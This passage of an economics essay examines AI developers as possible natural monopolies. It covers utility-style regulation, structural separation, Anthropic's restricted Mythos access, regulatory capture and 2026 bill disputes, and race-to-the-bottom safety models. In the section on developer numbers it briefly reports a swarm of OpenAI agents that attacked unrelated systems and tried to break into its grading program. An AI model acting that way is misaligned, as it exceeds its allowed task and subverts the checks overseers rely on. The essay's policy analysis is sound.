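- The regulator can let the developer choose between a fixed $4.3 billion and full reimbursement. The efficient developer takes the fixed payment and gains $100 million. The inefficient one would lose almost $2 billion that way, so it chooses reimbursement. The average payment falls to $5.65 billion.

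The regulator can tell from the choice of contract whether a developer is efficient, but an inefficient developer still wastes money. Laffont and Tirole's best set of contracts is usually a compromise in which the inefficient developer bears part of its costs and the efficient one keeps a somewhat larger profit.

Regulation by contract works when the regulator knows the range of possible costs. In AI that range is enormous, since DeepSeek trained a better model than GPT-4 for about a twentieth of GPT-4's reported cost. If a regulator had based its contracts on OpenAI's costs in 2023, they would have been far too generous by the end of 2024. The published costs of low-cost followers would give the regulator an outside check on the leader's costs, but a market with such followers has less need for a price regulator.

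### Access, separation and public supply

Governments can also leave a monopolist's profit unregulated and try to keep the monopolist from controlling neighboring markets. This is the main aim of Narechania and Sitaraman, who draw on the law of "networks, platforms, and utilities". They want rules that structure the markets for chips and cloud computing, as well as models, before harm occurs.

Narechania and Sitaraman's clearest tool is structural separation, which bars a firm from certain lines of business. In 1906, for example, the Hepburn Act stopped American railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they could not favor their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from models and applications, which would affect Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They would leave chips and cloud computing together for now, because combining them may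 have benefits. Separation is fairly easy to enforce, since regulators only have to check whether a company owns a forbidden business.

Separating the cloud business from the model business can raise prices if both keep their market power. In the example, a monopolist that owned both would charge $7 per million tokens. If each were a separate monopoly, the cloud company, with the same $2 cost, would charge the model company $7, and the model company would add its own markup and charge customers $9.50. Korinek and Vipra list the removal of such double markups among the benefits of integration. Narechania and Sitaraman recognize that a separated platform can still overcharge, so they suggest combining separation with rules on access and price.

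Under a non-discrimination rule, a firm may own several layers but must treat outside customers as it treats its own divisions, at published prices. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this second best to separating the layers, because regulators have to detect favoritism case by case. Favoritism is easy to hide in AI, where a developer could give its own products faster responses or earlier access to a new version. Korinek and Vipra point out that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put those companies ahead of their competitors.

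A duty to serve everyone would also cover rivals that want to distill the model. If the developer must sell them unlimited output, it cannot protect its lead, but if it may refuse suspected distillers, it can use that exception to turn away other competitors. The price matters just as much, because a leader that must sell access at marginal cost cannot recover its training costs, while one that sets its own price could charge enough to make the duty mean little. In *Verizon v. Trinko*, a 2004 telephone case, the US Supreme Court said that forced sharing may weaken the incentive to invest.

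Interoperability rules interfere less with prices. Regulators, for example, required phone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switch. The AI equivalent would be a common interface for every developer's models. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to use federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its data on its own machines.

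Korinek and Vipra also like federated learning, but they warn that data sharing clashes with privacy law. They suggest that antitrust authorities could restrict sharing within a single corporate group by stopping a cloud division from passing certain data to the division that builds models. To slow a leader that uses its best model to build the next one, they would consider making laboratories disclose their model designs and research results. Disclosure would help followers catch up faster, including any that a government would prefer to keep behind, and would reduce the reward for making a discovery first.

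Public supply is the most direct response to a private monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public option, a government service that competes with private ones, mainly for cloud computing and data. They cite a supercomputer that Japan was building for its AI companies. They also want the US National AI Research Resource, a proposed program to provide computing for researchers, to run its own machines. They argue that if the program only bought time from the big cloud companies, public money would strengthen its intended competitors.

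A public service that charged only its running cost would amount to Hotelling's subsidy, at the same cost to taxpayers. A public model would also need constant replacement, whereas a public computing center can stay useful for years. The cheapest version would be a good open model that the government kept a few months behind the frontier, and private developers already supply models like that.

Their last proposal is cooperative ownership, as at the American food company Land O'Lakes. Users would own and govern a model or a research cloud, perhaps earning their stake by contributing data. A cooperative has little reason to overcharge its members. But without outside shareholders, it would find it harder to raise billions of dollars for the next training run.

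### Acting early or waiting

Narechania and Sitaraman argue against waiting to regulate, partly because of the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, regulators know too little to control it well, and by the time they understand it, the industry has become hard to change. They think the cost structure of AI is already clear enough to act on, even though the products keep changing. OpenAI quickly lost its lead among business customers, which suggests that the case for acting now is stronger for chips and cloud computing than for models.

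They also doubt that antitrust law will be enough. To win a US case over predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out rivals), a plaintiff must show that the accused firm could later recoup its losses. Courts have been reluctant to make firms deal with their competitors. Each case also concerns only one company and may take years.

Goldstein and Salib suggest doing "nothing, at least for now", even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. Utility regulation avoids duplicated spending by accepting a single supplier and managing its price and quality. They think the innovation from competing laboratories is worth far more than this saving, and that a regulator setting quality standards would have to pick the winning approach in advance.

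Goldstein and Salib object to the rest of the list for other reasons. Private investors are already putting a lot of money into AI, so public money would mostly replace theirs, and a public laboratory would have to match rumored pay packages of $100 million to hire top engineers. Developers have no profits to share with cooperative members because they spend everything on research. Goldstein and Salib would make an exception for a public laboratory with a specific goal that the market neglects.

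The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Goldstein and Salib object most strongly to price and quality controls, and accept that measures to increase competition fit their analysis. They complain that managing a monopoly is incompatible with promoting competition. That is true within one market, but a government could regulate cloud prices while encouraging competition among models.

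### Does some market power help innovation?

Goldstein and Salib add that today's concentration may be close to ideal. Firms need enough competition to keep them working and enough profit to make the work worthwhile, an idea they attribute to Aghion and Howitt's work on creative destruction. The 1990 paper they cite does not contain this idea. In its basic model, more competition always reduces research because it reduces the winner's profit.

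*Competition and Innovation* (2005), a later paper by Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, compared profit margins with patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, for 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994. Innovation was highest in industries with middling competition, where margins averaged around 5% of sales after a charge for the cost of capital. It was lower where competition was weaker or stronger, so the graph is an upside-down U.

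In their explanation, the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the rivals are. When two firms are level, tougher competition reduces what each earns by standing still, so both innovate more to get ahead. When one firm is behind, tougher competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it innovates less. As level firms innovate to get ahead, more industries end up with a leader and a laggard, and the second effect becomes the larger one.

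Under this theory, more competition could either increase or reduce innovation in AI. Frontier laboratories are nearly level and keep overtaking each other, so more competition should push them to innovate. But the cheap followers that Goldstein and Salib rely on are laggards, and tougher competition could discourage them from innovating.

The measured curve is also inconclusive. In 2026, Anthropic's operating margin fell from about 8% to about −3% in three months, moving from one side of the British peak to the other. Counting research as an investment instead of a running cost would put the margin far above that peak. The British results may not carry over to other countries. Aamir Hashmi repeated the study with American manufacturers in 2013 and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose, with no peak in the middle. The difficulty of regulating a product that changes this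 fast is a better argument for waiting than the claim that four leading firms is about the right number.

### A duty to serve and a dangerous model

Utilities normally have to serve everyone who pays, but on April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic restricted access because the same skill would help criminals.

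The restriction quickly became a competition issue. JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley had access by late April, and Bank of America had reportedly been testing the model from the start, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. On May 13, Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank said that banks in the euro area had no access (Reuters' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*, 2026). Large American banks were meanwhile rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found (The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks*). Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions" (teiss' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*).

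A strict duty to serve would have forced Anthropic to sell to hackers as well as banks, or to keep the model to itself. But utility law has rarely been so strict. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* shows that American law has long combined a duty to serve with a right, and sometimes a duty, to refuse for good reasons. A carrier can refuse explosives even if they are unlikely to go off, and a train company can turn away a drunk passenger until he is sober.

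The law has also tried to prohibit refusals that merely protect the firm. In the 1973 *Otter Tail* case, a power company refused to sell wholesale electricity to towns that had set up their own utilities, or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. The Supreme Court found this anticompetitive, though it accepted that the company could refuse if carrying the power threatened its ability to serve the public.

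By that standard, keeping Mythos Preview from the general public looks reasonable. The software developer Willison (2026) thought so on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic does not seem to have used the danger as an excuse to shut out competitors, since Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models, were among the first partners. Refusing access is harder to justify for a European bank that is as careful as JPMorgan, because it poses no greater danger and needs the same protection. Anthropic could reasonably say that it had to start somewhere and that vetting takes time, but those are reasons to set up a queue with published rules.

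Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October, Anthropic let security professionals apply for three levels of access. A regulator could turn this into a limited duty to serve, under which the developer must accept every applicant that meets published conditions, on the same terms, and give reasons when it refuses. Regulating the price would be harder. After free credits ran out, partners were to pay $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell how much of the difference was due to higher costs.

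Sitaraman also asks who should make these decisions. Private firms may keep serving harmful customers who are profitable, and a chief executive's choice is more worrying than a department applying public rules. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. But government decisions are not always narrower or better targeted. On June 12, Anthropic disabled its newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a US directive told it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A rule based on nationality does not distinguish a German bank's security team from a foreign hacker.

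Competition also limits how long any refusal can work. Payment Expert (2026) reports that when Anthropic restricted access, OpenAI offered its support to the European Commission and EU governments. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A lone developer could keep a dangerous model from the public for as long as it or its regulator wished, but with several developers the restriction mainly gives people time to fix the flaws. A careful bank loses some of that time every month it waits for access.

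## Regulatory capture

Every method of regulating a monopoly relies on a regulator that acts for the public. According to Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of a study by Korinek and Vipra, AI companies could become powerful enough to steer regulation, or deregulation, to their own benefit. This is called regulatory capture, and the idea is much older than AI.

### Theories of capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually seek out regulation and get it on terms that suit them. A government can keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes or fix prices, and firms offer votes and campaign money in return. Stigler noted that the American airline regulator had not let in a new major carrier since Congress created it in 1938. He also found that in the 1930s, states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many of them.

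Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) gives customers some influence too. A politician needs support from both the firm and its buyers, so the price ends up between the one buyers want and the one the firm wants. In the earlier example of a single AI developer with a marginal cost of $2 per million tokens, profit before fixed costs at a price *p* is (*p* − 2)(12 − *p*) billion dollars, and buyers gain (12 − *p*)²/2 billion. Suppose a politician gives a dollar of profit α times the weight of a dollar gained by buyers, with α at least 1. The price that wins the most support is

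*p* = (14α − 12) / (2α − 1).

Capture is a matter of degree in Peltzman's theory. The price is $2 if α is 1 and $5.33 if α is 2, and it approaches the monopolist's $7 only when α is very large.

Some definitions of capture are too broad to be useful here. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, for whom capture can mean any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That would include a hospital giving honest evidence about a dangerous drug. Under the narrower definition used earlier, the hospital's influence would be capture only if the resulting rule served the regulated firms instead of the public.

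A firm may also profit from a rule that deserves to pass. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is named for two groups that supported bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because closed shops sent them customers. The bootleggers' profit doesn't show whether the ban was a good law. It would be capture if the bootleggers had persuaded legislators to keep the ban but cut the budget for catching illegal sellers. An AI developer might likewise favor mandatory safety tests both because they prevent disasters and because it already pays for such tests while its rivals don't.

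Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a concentrated industry can lobby more easily. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion a year to an industry and costs $100 million to get passed. With four equal firms, each gains $250 million a year, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. With 100 equal firms, each gains $10 million a year and would rather let the others pay. If the rule costs 100 million customers $10 each, hardly any of them will write to oppose it.

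Olson's argument assumes that the large firms want the same thing. AI developers often want different things, since some publish their weights and others sell access to a private model. Small firms can also find a sponsor, such as a16z, which lobbies for the startups it invests in.

### Compliance as a fixed cost

Testing a model for hacking skills takes the same work whether the model has a thousand users or a billion, so much of the cost of a safety rule is fixed. Under the free-entry formula given earlier, *n* + 1 = √(*V* / *F*), a market with *V* at $100 billion and *F* at $4 billion supports four firms. If compliance adds $2.25 billion to each firm's fixed cost, *F* rises to $6.25 billion and the market supports three.

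| Compliance cost per firm | Firms | Price per million tokens | Profit of each after all fixed costs | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $4.00 | $0 | $32.0 billion |
| $0.1 billion | 3 | $4.50 | $2.15 billion | $28.1 billion |
| $2.25 billion | 3 | $4.50 | $0 | $28.1 billion |

Large firms should prefer the cheaper rule. Both rules drive out the fourth firm, but the expensive one also costs the other three everything they gain from its exit. A company trying to block entry would look for rules just costly enough to stop the next rival. In this example a small cost is enough because four firms only just break even. If each made $1 billion in profit, a $100 million rule would drive out none of them and leave all four worse off.

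A $100 million cost can affect a startup much more than a frontier developer, since it is a small part of the developer's budget and more than most startups have. Rules that apply to each model can also favor companies with few models. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, says that big laboratories can absorb such costs "especially when their product is a single model family". If assessing each model costs $2 million, a laboratory that releases five a year pays $10 million, while a company that customizes 200 for business clients pays $400 million.

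Lawmakers try to avoid regulatory capture with size thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations have lighter duties, such as publishing a report on the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore overstated the exemption when he wrote that it covers smaller companies completely.

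Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June 2026 proposal covers models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, but only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Based on their 2025 figures, MiniMax and Z.ai would both be exempt.

A regulatory test based only on training compute is much harder on small firms. The European Union's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk. At the price DeepSeek reported for V3, a training run of that size would cost about $15 million. The leading models now take around 10^27 calculations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, so the threshold is about 100 times lower than what they use.

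In the a16z post *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that nobody can say exactly what a model cost to train. If one developer spends $10 million adapting a base model that cost another developer $40 million, the total could be counted as either $10 million or $50 million. They prefer a threshold based on revenue, because a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors.

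One possible revenue threshold, from a Texas proposal, is $100 billion. That would exempt Anthropic, whose annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion. A revenue test also exempts a newcomer that has built a dangerous model but has few customers, and xAI's quick rise suggests that this could easily happen. Anthropic's $1 billion research-spending test would cover such a company, but it would also subject some startups to regulation before they earn much.

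### Expertise and dependence

Regulators also depend on companies for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that policymakers who know little about a new technology turn to people who understand it, and in AI those people mostly work for the dominant companies. Their advice may be honest and still reflect what is convenient for their employers.

More funding can't quickly fix a regulator's lack of expertise, because the regulator has to hire from the same small pool of experts as the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, to evaluate frontier models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore have little effect, and a company could weaken the rule by lobbying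 against the agency's budget without opposing the rule itself.

Private evaluators have a different weakness when developers pay them. An evaluator with 50 equal clients loses 2% of its income if one leaves, but an evaluator with five loses 20%. A ban on paying for favorable results doesn't remove this pressure, since the client can choose another evaluator next year. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government evaluations could be faster and more independent.

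Governments can also come to depend on the AI services they regulate. A regulator's threat to withdraw an unsafe model from sale is hard to believe if the tax office and half the country's banks run on that model. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites a Financial Times report that the British government was assessing the damage the country would suffer if it lost access to frontier models. The review followed the US restrictions on Fable 5 in June.

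Those restrictions also show that the American government was not yet too dependent to act, since customers had other models until Fable 5 came back. With only one supplier, the same order would have hurt the government much more. Fines remain a credible threat for longer as dependence grows, because they don't interrupt the service. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June proposal, would tie fines to a company's global revenue and raise them for repeat violations.

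### Evidence of influence

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what capture would look like in the United States and how companies were trying to achieve it. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. They described these channels of influence most often:

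| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which issues policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what policymakers find out | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials deferring to prestigious people | 7 |
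| Media capture | 7 |

These counts reflect what experts noticed and cannot show how often the companies succeeded. But direct lobbying was not the experts' most common answer, so official lobbying reports probably miss much of the industry's influence.

OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent more than $24 million in 2024. Campaign spending is larger. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Large firms are spending on politics, as Olson's theory predicts, but they are partly spending against each other.

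*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies are probably not the main source of regulatory capture. It says they have seldom lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades, though large ones have used existing rules to their advantage. It predicts that professions threatened by AI, such as law, medicine and teaching, would pressure a central AI regulator. A regulator captured by lawyers might ban AI legal advice, which would hurt both AI developers and the public.

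### The disputes of 2026

The argument over Anthropic's motives resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, repeated his view that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. He added that a licensing agency would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China.

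Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. It favors more rigorous testing for frontier models than for others. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the computing power it needs. He thought open weights would help only somewhat, because running them also takes chips.

Kahn sided with Amodei on the value of regulation. He wrote that restaurant chains find health rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison works for the value of safety rules but not for their effect on competition, because diners would hardly notice if San Francisco lost 100 restaurants, while a market with four AI developers would change a great deal if it lost one.

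On September 29, the leading laboratories signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. Amodei wrote that it called for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The accord puts no burden on small developers, so it can't be a barrier to entry. A voluntary agreement is quicker to reach than a law.

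The accord's weakness is that nothing compels the companies to honor it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted that eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. If capture means weak regulation, which is what the 17 experts mostly feared, the accord is a more likely example than anything Amodei has proposed in public, but this depends on whether the accord delays a law, which nobody can know yet.

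Politico published a confidential Anthropic draft of a federal safety bill on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state laws.

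Anthropic's AI bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced on July 23 (*Congress moves at tech pace*). He argued that Anthropic's bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. Overriding state laws would also end useful experiments, since states have been trying different approaches (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

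Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that congressional offices had asked to see the company's June ideas as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the company's ideas about slowing AI were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that even an incomplete draft shows Congress what a company would accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the bill.

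Sacks attacked the same draft from the other side, writing that its threshold of 10^25 calculations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both criticisms could be right. A law that imposed fixed costs on newcomers but rarely stopped a leader from releasing a model would be close to what Stigler described. The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June proposal address part of Sacks's complaint for now, but more companies will pass fixed dollar limits as the industry grows.

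On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and slower progress at the frontier. As quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the proposal would let the government block both releases and internal training runs that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

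The November plan is much stricter than the October draft. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports with approval that federal law would mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies that complied would still be liable for harm. Lifland also supports the testing and inside evaluators, but wants a pause as soon as possible. His group estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

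Sacks called the plan regulatory capture and said its fixed costs would fall hardest on companies that make many small custom models. His argument is strongest where a small company adapts a large open model, because the regulator might count all the computing that went into the original. The waiting period is the weakest part of his case, since it would apply only to the most capable models and would give followers time to catch up. A shared slowdown could still save the leading companies money by letting them all spend less on competing with each other. That is one reason to be wary of the leaders' separate request for an antitrust waiver, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls a ruse.

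### Telling capture from sincere agreement

A company's motives matter less than the text of the rule, since a company can back a good law for selfish reasons or a bad law out of sincere concern. But motives help predict what the company will ask for when officials write the details. The best evidence of those motives is what the company chooses when safety and profit conflict.

A company that wants regulation to keep out rivals would be expected to oppose a large exemption for small firms. Amodei says Anthropic objected to the low threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later supported SB 53, which has a $500 million threshold. If that account is accurate, it counts against Sacks's theory.

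Another possible sign of regulatory capture is a difference between what a company says publicly and what it gives to legislators. The evidence here goes against Anthropic. Its June proposal asked for more power to block dangerous models than existing law provided, while the draft it circulated privately arguably provided less. The November essay moved back toward the public position. The next draft Anthropic sends to Congress will be better evidence of its position than the essay, especially if it keeps the broad blocking power and leaves state laws alone.

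Following a proposed rule before it becomes law is weaker evidence of sincerity. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day waiting period and has delayed the start of its next training run by six weeks. These steps slow it down and do nothing to keep out rivals. But 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 it wants the law to require. A sincere company might stop at 14 days because its competitors aren't waiting, but so might a company that wanted a good reputation with little sacrifice. Amodei says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit.

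Once a law is in force, its effects are easier to observe than its sponsors' motives. If compliance is a serious barrier, some developers will probably keep their revenue or spending just under the law's threshold, and investors will probably put less money into companies about to cross it. Few developers are near any threshold, so a statistical test would prove little, and interviews with founders who gave up may be more useful. Enforcement records would also help. An agency that fines small developers for late paperwork but never delays a large developer's release is probably captured, even if the law itself was good.

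## The number of developers and safety oversight

The number of AI developers, the size of the leader's lead, and the strength of outside oversight can change separately, but arguments about whether fewer developers would make AI safer often conflate them. In 2023, many laboratories were training large models, but OpenAI was well ahead of them all. By late 2024, the top four laboratories were nearly level. In October 2026, outsiders gained much more access to Anthropic, although the number of its rivals had not changed.

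### Why fewer developers could be safer

Inspectors have to learn how each developer works. Anthropic has taken in six people from the model-testing nonprofit METR. At that rate, five developers would need 30 inspectors and twenty would need 120, and such experts are scarce.

More developers may mean a higher risk of an accident. If each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and the chances are independent, the yearly risk of at least one disaster is 2% with one developer and about 9.6% with five. This assumes that the risk depends on the number of developers. If it depends on the number of experiments, a single developer that runs as many as the five combined is no safer.

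*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Other companies, including Anthropic, have had milder incidents of the same kind.

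A leading developer can also use its lead to test models more carefully. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader can test a model for two months and still release it first. If the rival is a week behind, even a 14-day test would let the rival release first. Because the time available for testing depends on the nearest rival, the pressure to shorten it may be stronger between two evenly matched developers than among ten with one far ahead.

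### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a game in which several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

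A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The constant μ measures how much skill matters. Abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so if μ is 10, differences in skill between teams usually outweigh that gain.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But its AI also becomes riskier by ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

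*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins and the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

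*s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition. The number of teams matters only because a larger field usually has a smaller gap between the top two teams. The average gap is μ/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five when μ is 2.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when *e* is 1:

| What teams know | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
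|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Knowledge also raises the risk in these examples, because a team that knows it is close to winning or losing has a reason to take risks. In AI, public leaderboards show everyone how close the race is. In late 2024, users only slightly preferred the best model to the runner-up. With a gap that small and strong enmity between teams, the race model would predict very little caution.

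The game is harsher than the AI market in some ways. It has only one winner, whereas real laboratories that fall behind can sell older models and try again. Precautions in the game only slow a team down, but real customers will pay for a model that does not delete their files. The game also leaves out intervention from outside the race. If a regulator could enforce a minimum safety of 0.8 on five teams with no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster when μ is 2 would fall from 60% to 20% without changing the number of teams.

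Han and colleagues add rewards and punishments to a different model of an AI race. They find that punishment can slow down reckless developers, but too much of it can also reduce innovation.

### Leaders, laggards and what they know

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that gradually learn more about a risky technology. In each period, a country can wait or deploy it, and the version most likely to win is also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both. The danger changes a great deal even though the number of competitors stays at two.

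When the two countries are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard does not use a risky version unless it catches up, so a large gap is safer. But a hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader will use a risky version, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. Letting it catch up would reduce the danger.

This result complicates the idea of protecting a leader's margin. A rule that slows every follower could leave a competitor strong enough to keep racing but so far behind that it could win only by neglecting safety. The model is about states seeking a military or political advantage, though, and most AI companies probably lose less by coming second than a state would. The result seems more relevant to the United States and China than to OpenAI and Anthropic.

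Better safety research can also increase risk in their model. Suppose a country chooses a cautious AI system with a 5% chance of disaster over a powerful one with a 20% chance. If researchers cut the powerful system's risk to 10%, the country may switch to it, which would double the chance of disaster. Further improvements eventually make everyone safer, and that happens sooner when hostility is high, because very hostile countries were already using the powerful system.

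In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reach a more favorable conclusion about information. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or drastically cut safety if they are close. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, unless a small advantage almost guarantees victory. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, any advantage guarantees victory, which helps explain why their results are more pessimistic.

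Rivals can sometimes agree not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries using nuclear power are not building weapons. When winning the race is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A rival that is almost level may prefer to keep racing, and a leader has little reason to share discoveries with a rival that could never catch up.

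### Why fewer developers could be more dangerous

Outsiders learn a lot by comparing developers. If one company says that a safety test takes a year, a regulator can ask why its rival finished in three months. That claim would be much harder to check if there were only one developer. Scientists at one laboratory can also test whether a problem found at another appears in their own models, as milder versions of the OpenAI incident did. A regulator can forbid a model's release more easily when customers have another to use.

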